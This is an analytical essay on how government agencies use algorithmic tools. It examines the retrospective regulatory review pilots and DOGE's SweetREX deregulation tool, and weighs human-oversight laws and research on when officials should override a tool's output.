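*Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (Sharkey, 2023) draws on 48 interviews and describes four federal experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began the first in 2019 with RegExplorer, a program from the consulting firm Deloitte that groups regulations by topic and maps how they cite one another. The program found nearly 300 broken citations and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. It also found that HHS had never edited 85 per cent of its pre-1990 regulations. HHS sent the flagged provisions to experts in its agencies and in November 2020 issued a rule that corrected nearly 100 citations, along with misspellings and other small errors.

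Staff at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance programmes, found a fair number of false alarms in the tool's list, such as a citation that looked broken although the agency had replaced it elsewhere. The list was also very long, and looking up each entry in context took a lot of time. Experts at the Food and Drug Administration thought the tool had done a "pretty good job" but also found mistakes in its analysis. They checked only what the tool had flagged, so they could not find problems it had missed.

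The Department of Transportation's RegData Dashboard counts the words, conditional phrases and "restrictions" (terms such as "shall" and "must") in the department's 10,740 pages of regulations. According to Sharkey, critics object that this kind of count ignores words that relieve people of obligations, so it can make rules look more burdensome than they are. Staff had not tried the dashboard in a review, and it had not led to any regulatory action.

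The Department of Defense has a tool called GAMECHANGER that searches policy documents, maps the links between them and finds passages with similar meanings. According to a former official, it took four seconds to complete an analysis for Congress that had taken staff four months. Sharkey gives no figures on the quality of the answers. By March 2022 the department had not used the tool for retrospective review. A task force of officials had reviewed 716 regulations by hand, but their results can't be compared with GAMECHANGER's because the tool covered policy and guidance documents rather than regulations.

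In late 2021 and 2022, CMS and the General Services Administration, which supplies technology to other agencies, ran a three-month trial on rules about subsidies for portable oxygen equipment. A contractor translated the rules into a formal model that a computer could check for contradictions. CMS already knew that the rules defined eligible devices inconsistently and wanted to see whether the software would detect this. It did, and CMS considered the trial a success.

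This was a reasonable first test, and the closest any of the pilots came to comparing a tool's result with a human one. But it could not show whether the software would find problems that staff had missed, or how often it would wrongly flag rules without known faults. As Sharkey describes the four pilots, none had staff and the tool examine the same rules independently so that someone could check the disagreements.

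### Recommendation 2023-3

Sharkey wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS's Recommendation 2023-3, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), encourages agencies to consider tools for finding typographical errors, wrong cross-references, and rules that are outdated, redundant or overlapping. It also recommends that agencies train the staff who use the tools and that decision-makers assess the output carefully before relying on it. If a tool's analysis influences a new rule, the recommendation is that the agency explain how.

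ACUS deliberately left out the harder task of choosing which rules to change, strengthen or repeal to serve a statute's goals or reduce burdens, because it thought the risks and benefits of using tools for that were still unclear. HHS had been cautious for a similar reason. In January 2021 it adopted a rule, since withdrawn, under which its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them periodically, and it ruled out using AI for those reviews. HHS reasoned that a tool could detect whether anyone had amended a regulation in 30 years but could not easily apply the legal criteria, such as whether the regulation was still needed.

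Sharkey placed the boundary a little differently. Whether a cross-reference is wrong has an objectively correct answer, but whether an old rule is obsolete may not, and whether a rule is too burdensome is arguably a matter of opinion. On that view, some of the tasks ACUS considered suitable already require judgement. The ACUS recommendation also doesn't settle which result should stand when an official remains unsure after assessing the output.

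### SweetREX and the default of deletion

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review all their regulations with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* (2025). *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, a WIRED report reproduced by beSpacific, covers a tool named after DOGE member Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate on leave from the University of Chicago. SweetREX looks for sections of regulations that no statute requires and speeds up the process of changing them. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini model, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*.

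Sweet worked at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). eWeek, also relaying WIRED, describes a spreadsheet of about 1,000 entries in which the AI identified possible "overreach" in regulations and suggested new wording. A Washington Post story, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, draws on slides dated 1 July 2025 to describe a DOGE plan to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and cut roughly 100,000. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that HUD had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks.

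According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies had until 1 September to complete their own lists, which DOGE would combine into a list for deleting half of all federal regulations. The share DOGE expected the tool to mark for deletion was therefore the same as its target, so anyone reviewing the results had reason to ask whether DOGE had set the target or the expected share first.

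HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describes how the review software compared each section of a regulation with the statutes cited as its authority. The software marked the section as required by statute or not, and proposed deleting all of it, part of it or none of it. The document is a set of instructions and slides that the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

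DOGE's AI review of federal regulations had nine criteria. Four concerned legal authority, such as whether a rule went beyond the best reading of its statute. Three concerned policy: whether a rule's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits, whether it impeded innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdened businesses. The other two covered rules that only repeated a statute and rules that classified people by race. A slide on the model's inputs lists statutory texts but no evidence of what the rules had cost or achieved.

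Reviewers marked each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". Their instructions described the proposed eliminations as "the default case". The explanation they had to write depended on what they wanted to do.

| Tool's finding | Reviewer wants to | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not required by statute | Delete the section | None, unless the reviewer rejects the tool's reasoning |
| Not required by statute | Keep the section | Three or four sentences |
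| Required by statute | Keep the section | None, unless the reviewer rejects the tool's reasoning |
| Required by statute | Delete the section | About one sentence |

This arrangement favored the tool's result, which stood unless a reviewer gave written reasons for departing from it. It also favored deletion, because a reviewer who disagreed with the tool had to write about three times as much to keep a section as to delete one.

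Writing a few sentences about one section takes little time, but there were more than a thousand sections. If the two weeks included the staff's review, ten people working full-time would have had about 44 minutes for each section. Qualified reviewers were also scarce. HUD's general counsel's office had lost 39 per cent of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys, according to Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

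### Reported errors and the fate of the proposals

One HUD employee said that the tool had made several errors, according to a Post report relayed by TechSpot. The error rate across the 1,083 sections could be low or high, depending on how many had been checked thoroughly. The guide and slides that HUD released include a promise of 93 per cent time savings but no test of accuracy. According to a WIRED report relayed by The Independent, another source in the department said the idea of AI recommending changes to regulations sounded crazy, but appreciated how much the process relied on people to confirm the changes.

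A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the department meant the tool to add to its staff's judgement and expertise, not replace them, and declined to say how many regulations it was examining. The Daily Beast reported the statement in *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*, a headline that goes too far, since marking a section in a spreadsheet does not repeal it. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying the administration was exploring "all options".

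In May 2026 it was still unclear whether HUD had repealed anything on SweetREX's advice. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that, according to a person familiar with the released documents, this could not be determined from those documents or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD did not reply when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool. *Don’t Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, explains that Congress requires agencies to keep a public inventory of their AI uses. HUD's inventory did not include SweetREX.

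The Center for Progressive Reform mentions a report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used SweetREX to write all its deregulatory documents. If true, this would show heavy use of the tool, but not how often the bureau's staff had first rejected its advice.

### Disagreements of fact, law and policy

A reviewer and a tool can disagree about a regulation in three ways, and comparing their accuracy helps resolve some of these disagreements much more than others.

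If the tool reports that a regulation cites a provision that no longer exists, and a lawyer thinks the citation is correct, someone can look it up. An agency could have both check the same 500 citations, look up every one on which they disagree, and count the false alarms and misses on each side. It would then only need to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. A false alarm takes a few minutes if a person checks before changing the text, so the agency could tolerate many of them, though CMS's experience shows that the minutes add up.

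Courts decide authoritatively whether a statute requires a rule, but only when someone challenges the regulation. To compare accuracy, an agency could ask experienced lawyers to judge a random sample of sections without seeing the tool's findings. A separate panel could then settle the disagreements without knowing which answers came from the tool. The panel's answers would be a proxy for a court's decisions, fairly reliable when the tool had overlooked a clause ordering the department to issue the rule and less so when the statute was ambiguous.

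A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that a language model could not make reasoned judgements of this kind. The official had in mind *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must interpret statutes for themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is unclear. The official said the decision only vaguely describes how Congress can delegate authority. But human lawyers have to apply the same vague decision, and a blind comparison could show whether they do it better than a model. The answer may change as models improve.

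Even a correct answer to the legal question does not settle whether to delete a rule, because Congress often permits rules that it does not require. Suppose a statute lets HUD set conditions for a housing grant, and HUD requires recipients to keep repair records for five years. A reviewer could correctly object that auditors need the five-year rule, even though the tool was right that no statute requires it. HUD's guide let reviewers defend a section as necessary for another reason, but it made deletion the default, so the absence of a legal requirement counted as a reason to repeal.

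The remaining disagreement is over the policy question of whether a rule is worth keeping. Parts of this question are factual, since an agency can estimate what the repair records cost landlords and how much fraud they reveal, and later check whose forecast was closer. But two people who accept the same figures may still disagree about how much paperwork is worth imposing to prevent a given amount of fraud. Skerry mentions clean air and clean water as benefits that are especially hard to quantify.

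A judge and a bail tool predict the same event, though they may weigh errors differently. In a policy dispute about a regulation, the two sides may disagree only about how much weight to give each kind of error, and counting errors cannot settle that. Three of SweetREX's nine criteria require this kind of judgement.

### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make, change and repeal rules. An agency must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment and explain its final decision. It must also disclose the technical studies and data that informed the proposal, as Skerry explains. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency's decision must be reasonable and reasonably explained. These requirements apply to general rules, whereas the due process that Michigan's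 claimants lacked protects people in individual cases.

Repeals have to meet the same standard under the Act. In a 1983 case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court held that the government had not adequately justified repealing a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. HUD's form mainly asked for reasons to keep a rule, even though the Act requires an agency to justify removing one.

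That does not make the form unlawful. Courts review the decision an agency issues and the reasons it gives, and officials may start from a draft recommendation. SweetREX also supplied a rationale for each deletion and could draft the notice, so a published proposal would have contained reasons. DOGE promised in one of its slides that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect agencies in court. But a reviewer who clicked "agree" might not have checked whether the evidence supported the repeal, and the form would not show whether they had.

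The harm from presuming the tool is right depends on the kind of question. When HHS corrected its broken citations, it used the Administrative Procedure Act's good-cause exception to skip public comment. The presumption does little harm there, because a quick check confirms the reason for the change. If an agency repeals a rule because the statute does not allow it, a court will decide that legal question for itself, whether a person or the tool raised it first. But if the statute allows the rule without requiring it, the agency has to explain why the rule is no longer worth having, and the statutory texts that SweetREX uses contain little of the evidence the agency would need.

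The Center for Progressive Reform also objects that an agency may not base a rule on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, and nobody can fully trace which factors influenced a commercial language model's output. Officials' motives are hard to trace too, so courts examine the decision-making process instead. The objection is therefore most serious when the agency has no reasoning beyond the model's rationale. It is much weaker if an official has worked through the statute and the evidence and would defend the repeal without the tool.

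An agency may also have to explain how the developers designed and prompted a tool, and how staff checked its answers, according to a legal analysis that Skerry quotes. HUD's slides mention more than 8,000 words of prompts. In the released copy, a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" is blank except for a reference to the freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations. Readers of the slides cannot tell how strict DOGE told the tool to be, though a court could still ask for more detail.

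Public comments could serve as a third review and catch mistakes that staff had missed. SweetREX's designers also planned to use the software at that stage, to group the comments by argument and draft the final rule, with staff choosing which arguments to include. The guide also let reviewers suggest a faster procedure for repeals they did not expect to be controversial. A reviewer who had accepted the tool's recommendation without much thought would have little basis for predicting who might object.

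An agency can therefore favor the tool's result by default and comply with the Act, if that default only determines where staff begin. For every repeal, an official would still have to give reasons supported by the evidence and answer serious objections. That work would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, especially for rules that no statute requires but that someone relies on.

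### The case for presuming that the tool is right

Agencies rarely have time to review their old rules. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, which supports the project, estimates that reviewing 100,000 regulations takes 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each. A saving of 93 per cent would cut each review to about two and a half hours. The former Labor Department official disputed the slides' assumptions because people often take weeks to review the comments on a single rule. If so, the existing process is slower than DOGE assumed, and a reliable tool could save more time than DOGE claimed.

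Skerry argues that checking AI-generated work would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. That may be true of the full record behind a complicated rule, but it is much less likely for citations, because checking 300 flagged errors is quicker than searching every HHS regulation for them.

A tool also applies the same questions to every section. Sharkey found that the Department of Education usually reviewed a rule only after an employee or an outsider happened to notice a problem, so many faults could go unnoticed for years. The tool may still give different answers when asked the same question about the same section, which HUD could have tested easily by running the same sections through it twice. If the tool misreads a phrase that appears in 50 sections, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

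Incentives are another good reason to make deletion the default. When the Department of Defense reviewed its 716 regulations, the officials who had written the rules briefed the task force on them. They knew most about why each rule existed, but they may have been reluctant to call their own work unnecessary. A deletion default forces such officials to justify a rule to someone else, and a rule that nobody can defend in four sentences may well be obsolete.

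The person who could have defended a rule may have left. About 2,300 HUD employees accepted an offer to resign in April 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. Tenants and others whom a rule protects could not write in the spreadsheet either, and would have had to wait for the public comment period, if there was one. An unexplained "agree" is therefore weak evidence that a rule is useless, much like the unanswered questionnaires that Michigan's unemployment agency treated as evidence of fraud.

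An agency could keep most of these advantages without presuming that the tool is right. It could ask reviewers for an explanation of the same length whether they want to keep or delete a rule, and whether or not the tool agrees. It could give the first review to someone outside the office that wrote the rule, so that staff would not be defending their own work. That person could judge a random sample of sections before seeing the tool's findings, which would give the agency the human-only result that all four pilots and SweetREX lacked.

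An administration that wants fewer regulations can set a high standard for keeping them, as far as the statute allows. This choice is political and does not depend on whether a person or a tool is more accurate. However, officials must defend the standard as their own and show why each repealed rule failed to meet it.

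## Laws that give a person the last word

An official who repeals a regulation on a tool's advice must still be able to defend the repeal. For decisions about individuals, European, British and American rules go further and call for a person to oversee the decision, take part in it or reconsider it on request. None of these rules requires an agency to show that the person decides better than the tool.

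### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a general prohibition, so a decision can break the law even if the person affected never objects.

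Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. Public agencies will mostly rely on the third. The authorising law must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible subject for such a law, so a European government could authorise automated fraud findings. But the law must also require the agency to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, and Michigan's practice of averaging wages over a quarter would probably have violated that requirement.

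SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the company held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling was the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR,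 according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

A process can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if an official signs off at the end. How far the ruling applies is less clear when one agency both runs the tool and makes the final decision, because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations.

It is also hard to tell how much staff rely on a score, because they might have reached the same decision without it. Dane County's judge agreed with the tool in most hearings even without seeing its recommendation. To find out whether its staff are really deciding, an agency needs to have them decide some cases without the score.

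### The power to override, and the two-person check

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

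Article 14 does not say when an overseer should override a tool's output. An official who follows every output may comply as fully as one who reverses half of them. A default in favour of the tool, like the one for high scores in Allegheny County, could probably comply too, unless officials' workload made overriding it impractical.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people. An agency may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences. It adds that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator.

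This is a version of the rule that an agency acts only if both the person and the tool flag the case. Suppose a system produces 100 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, and a checker confirms 90 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. If a second, equally good checker works independently, both will confirm about 81 of the correct matches and 4 of the wrong ones. The second checker prevents 16 false alarms and adds 9 misses, which is worthwhile if the agency considers a miss less than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Much of the benefit disappears if the second checker can see the first one's answer and tends to agree, or if a blurred photograph misleads them both.

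The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check could take too long when police are looking for someone in a moving crowd. But a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption may remove the check where wrong matches do the most harm.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it was due to cover the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that delays in technical standards and national supervision made compliance more burdensome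 than lawmakers had expected.

Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using an Annex III system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied, though Article 22 of the GDPR would cover its decisions throughout.

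### American and British rules

In the United States, the main guidance for federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by adding someone to approve the output.

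Agencies must provide human oversight "suitable" for the use and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that the required practices were in place. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows.

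Even if a federal agency had run Michigan's system, claimants could not have relied on the memorandum in court the way they relied on due process, because it gives the public no rights. Its definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Michigan's fraud software.

The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, according to *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the government's plan for bringing it into force. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Ramsay's *UK data reform becomes reality*.

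Section 80 of the Act, *Automated decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act now allows most such decisions. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old prohibition now covers only significant decisions that rely at least partly on special category data, such as information about a person's health, ethnicity or political opinions. When an organisation makes a decision the Act allows, it must tell the people affected and let them respond, challenge the result and obtain human intervention. The government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, says that law-enforcement bodies can skip these safeguards for limited reasons, such as national security, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

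| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | To take part in the decision or, under an exception, to reconsider it on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities | High-risk AI systems | To oversee the system, with the power to override it |
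| US federal memorandum | 3 April 2025, with a year to document compliance | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | To oversee the AI and, when appropriate, hear appeals |
| UK Act, section 80 | 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | To reconsider the decision on request |

In most cases, the British rules let the tool's result stand until the person affected objects. This saves staff time, but it can correct only errors that hurt the claimant, because someone whose benefit claim the tool wrongly approves will not ask for a review. It also depends on people knowing in time that they can object, which many of Michigan's claimants did not.

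### What an answerable official can add

Laws that give a person the last word would be worth having if an official can do things for the person affected that a tool can't. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises these laws but also explains their appeal. Many public-sector tools advise "street-level bureaucrats", such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply policy to individuals. These officials have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances, and the two aims conflict. A tool helps with consistency, but an official with discretion can do more to respond to individual circumstances, because the people who write a rule can't foresee every case.

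An official can start by listening to the claimant. Michigan's agency reversed some of its fraud findings after contacting claimants and learning something new. It could have entered some of this information, such as a corrected wage, into the software and rerun the case. But a claimant may also mention something nobody thought to include in the data, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and only a person can then decide how much it matters.

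The official can also explain the result, provided she made up her own mind or knows how the tool reached its score. OQ could not find out why her score was low, because SCHUFA would not tell her and the lender did not know. An official who treats a score as one consideration among several can at least explain her own reasons, but one who simply adopts it can explain it no better than OQ's lender could.

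Finally, someone must answer for the decision. A court can question an official, and a manager can retrain or dismiss her. Michigan's officials argued that the software had made the fraud findings, which amounted to denying that anyone at the agency was answerable for them. An agency could reply that whoever chose the tool and its cut-off is answerable for its results. That person can defend the policy but probably can't tell a claimant why the agency disbelieved her.

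Making an official answerable for each case has a drawback too, because she may choose the decision that is easiest to defend. Albright's work in Kentucky suggests that judges may follow a recommendation partly because it lets them share the blame.

### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, which he considers the least demanding of three approaches. The policies often appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either. When they cite evidence on how people work with algorithms, they usually express doubts, mainly that people rely on the algorithm too much.

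He concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty tool because it expects its staff to catch the mistakes. When they miss one, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior employee.

This second argument depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. If the agency would have rejected the tool without a human check, an ineffective check leads to errors that would not otherwise have happened. If it would have used the tool anyway, a weak check may still catch a few mistakes, but it could also make decisions worse, as most judges' overrides did in the mid-Atlantic city.

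Some of the evidence does not fit Green's first argument. Call screeners in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and social workers in Colorado apparently used a similar score to make better decisions without simply following it. Because the results differ so much between places, they support his demand for evidence about each arrangement more than his general claim that oversight does not work.

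Instead of banning algorithms or letting them decide alone, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing any plan to use one in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. It would then publish the justification, which would have to pass a public review before the agency could use the algorithm.

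The American memorandum already requires part of this. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefit against the existing process, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. But the memorandum does not require the agency to show that its staff can catch the tool's mistakes, or to get public approval.

Green's proposal would protect people from untested tools, but it favours the agency's current practice, because staff who decide without a tool would not have to prove that they decide well, even if a tool would make fewer mistakes. Good evidence can also take years to collect, as it did in Dane County. A small agency could reasonably rely on a trial from a similar place and then test its own staff on past cases with known outcomes, including some where the tool was wrong.

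### What an override rate can show

Counting how often officials override the tool cannot yet show how Article 14 works, because the article does not apply until December 2027, and the British rules have been in force only since February 2026. In settings not covered by these laws, override rates have ranged from 18 per cent among judges in the mid-Atlantic city to 61 per cent among Swedish radiologists who were instructed to recall the highest-scoring women.

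These rates are weak evidence of whether the overrides were right. The radiologists' decisions not to recall mostly look sound, while the judges' overrides mostly made things worse. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody reads the files. An agency can find out which by following up the cases or by adding known errors to the workload and checking whether staff notice them.

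### Three Dutch experiments

A power to override a tool has little effect if officials defer to the tool's result because a computer produced it. Researchers have found this tendency, called automation bias, among pilots and in healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to look for it in public decisions. Participants received a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence.

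| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 citizens | No evidence | Not tested |
| Second | 904 citizens | No evidence | Yes, for both kinds of advice |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The results are reassuring in that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert who gave the same advice. But they may have relied too much on both, which the comparison could not detect. The warning in Article 14 applies to relying too much on the tool, even if people rely on experts just as much. Answering a survey is also easier than deciding real cases all day, a job in which following the tool would save time.

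The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. Participants did this, with no significant difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected a stronger effect with the algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might make people feel free to act on a prejudice.

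The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both timing and participants, and civil servants might have answered differently from other citizens even without the scandal. If the scandal does explain the result, the effect may fade as people forget it.

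Selective adherence, where officials follow a tool's advice more often for some groups than others, can make decisions unfair even when the tool is fair. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, with the same accuracy in both. Officials act against 90 of the people flagged in the group with the worse reputation and 70 in the other. Their overall override rate is 20 per cent, which looks like a sign of independent judgment. The agency would notice the problem only if it counted overrides separately for each group.

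### Accuracy and legitimacy

Even if officials oversee a tool conscientiously, giving them the last word may lead to worse decisions for the public. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) examine why people often prefer human judgement to an algorithm. They distinguish three cases: the preference looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is known to be better, may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is better, and seems sensible when people are better.

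Some reasons for preferring a human decision-maker have little to do with performance. People like to feel in control, and some find it morally disturbing for an algorithm to judge anyone. People also react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to the same mistake by a person, so a tool that errs less often could still lose public support sooner. Others believe that an expert has information that the algorithm lacks. This belief can be sound, but an agency can check it against outcomes.

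In the mid-Atlantic city, giving judges the final decision meant that an estimated 24 more of every 1,000 people released missed court or were arrested again.

Sunstein and Gaffe accept that accuracy may not be the only thing that matters. Legitimacy is a separate reason to give humans authority. An agency is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its right to decide, even when they think it has decided wrongly. Green writes that agencies derive their legitimacy partly from their expertise and their freedom to respond to circumstances. He also cites Reuben Binns's argument that justice for an individual requires human judgement if the decision involves ethics and context. That argument would still hold if a tool were right more often than a person. A claimant whom the agency accuses of fraud, for example, can reasonably want someone to hear her account before it punishes her.

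Green also cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones. This is weaker support because the finding may simply reflect algorithm aversion. Such research helps an agency predict whether the public will accept a tool, which mattered a great deal for England's calculated grades, but public acceptance or rejection doesn't establish whether a process is fair.

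Legitimacy also depends on people other than the one whose case is being decided. A defendant whom a judge jails needlessly, for instance because of an out-of-state address, loses his liberty even though a human made the decision. The victim of a crime by someone the judge should have detained had no part in the hearing. An agency that accepts more errors for the sake of human judgement should be able to justify that choice to both the defendant and the victim.

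A law that gives a person the last word is hard to justify if the official barely listens, as in the mid-Atlantic city's short video hearings. If the law requires a person's involvement but gives her no time to consider the case, it can reduce accuracy without adding much legitimacy. Giving up some accuracy for legitimacy is more attractive in a fraud case, which may depend on what the claimant meant when she filled in a form. A woman having a mammogram can report a lump or a family history, but otherwise she has little to gain from a hearing and mainly needs an accurate reading.

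## Criteria for choosing which result to act on

The law usually leaves an agency some freedom to choose between the evaluator's result and the tool's. Researchers have proposed several general criteria for choosing, but each requires measurements that an agency's ordinary records do not provide.

### Improvement over the existing process

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, argue that officials' thinking and the procedures for collective decisions are already algorithms of a kind. They recommend judging each proposed digital tool separately and adopting it only if it meets the preconditions for machine learning and demonstrably improves on the status quo. According to Coglianese, the preconditions include a well-defined objective and a task the agency repeats many times. Deciding whether a regulation is unduly burdensome would probably not qualify, because the objective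 is in dispute.

To apply this test, an agency needs error counts for its staff and the tool on the same cases, and a ratio for how serious one type of error is relative to the other. It also needs figures for speed and expense, since a tool that is no more accurate than staff may still clear a backlog. The agency should compare staff and the tool separately on cases where only the tool gives a positive result and cases where only staff do, since the process that is better overall may be worse in one of these groups.

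A tool can also predict well without serving the agency's purpose. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2024) makes this objection. As summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the paper argues that basing consequential decisions on predictions is presumptively illegitimate, because such systems share flaws that technical fixes do not readily remove. The tool may predict the wrong target, or the population may change after training. People may have little chance to contest the result, and some may learn to game the tool.

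The objection is strongest when an agency measures improvement with the same proxy that the tool predicts. In Allegheny County, a tool could become better than screeners at predicting court-ordered removals without making any child safer. The Colorado trial partly addressed this problem by using hospital records instead.

But human decisions have similar flaws. Some judges in the mid-Atlantic city held a missing telephone number against defendants, who could hardly contest a reason they did not know about. Wang and colleagues therefore give an agency good reason to demand more evidence before it follows a tool, but they do not show that its staff serve its purpose better. That evidence would include a measure of an outcome closer to that purpose, recent data, and a record of how often people challenge results and how often they succeed.

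### A test for what the person knows

A person can be less accurate than a tool and still have useful information that the tool lacks. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two factors. The tool has data on only one but weighs it precisely, while the person has information on both but notices only whether each is high or low. The tool may make better predictions, but the person's judgement still contains information about the second factor that the tool can't provide.

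*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical test of whether human evaluators use relevant information that the tool lacks. The test uses pairs of cases identical on every fact available to the tool. Suppose a doctor admits one of two matched patients to hospital and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to need urgent treatment. If she had no relevant information beyond the recorded facts, she was as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one.

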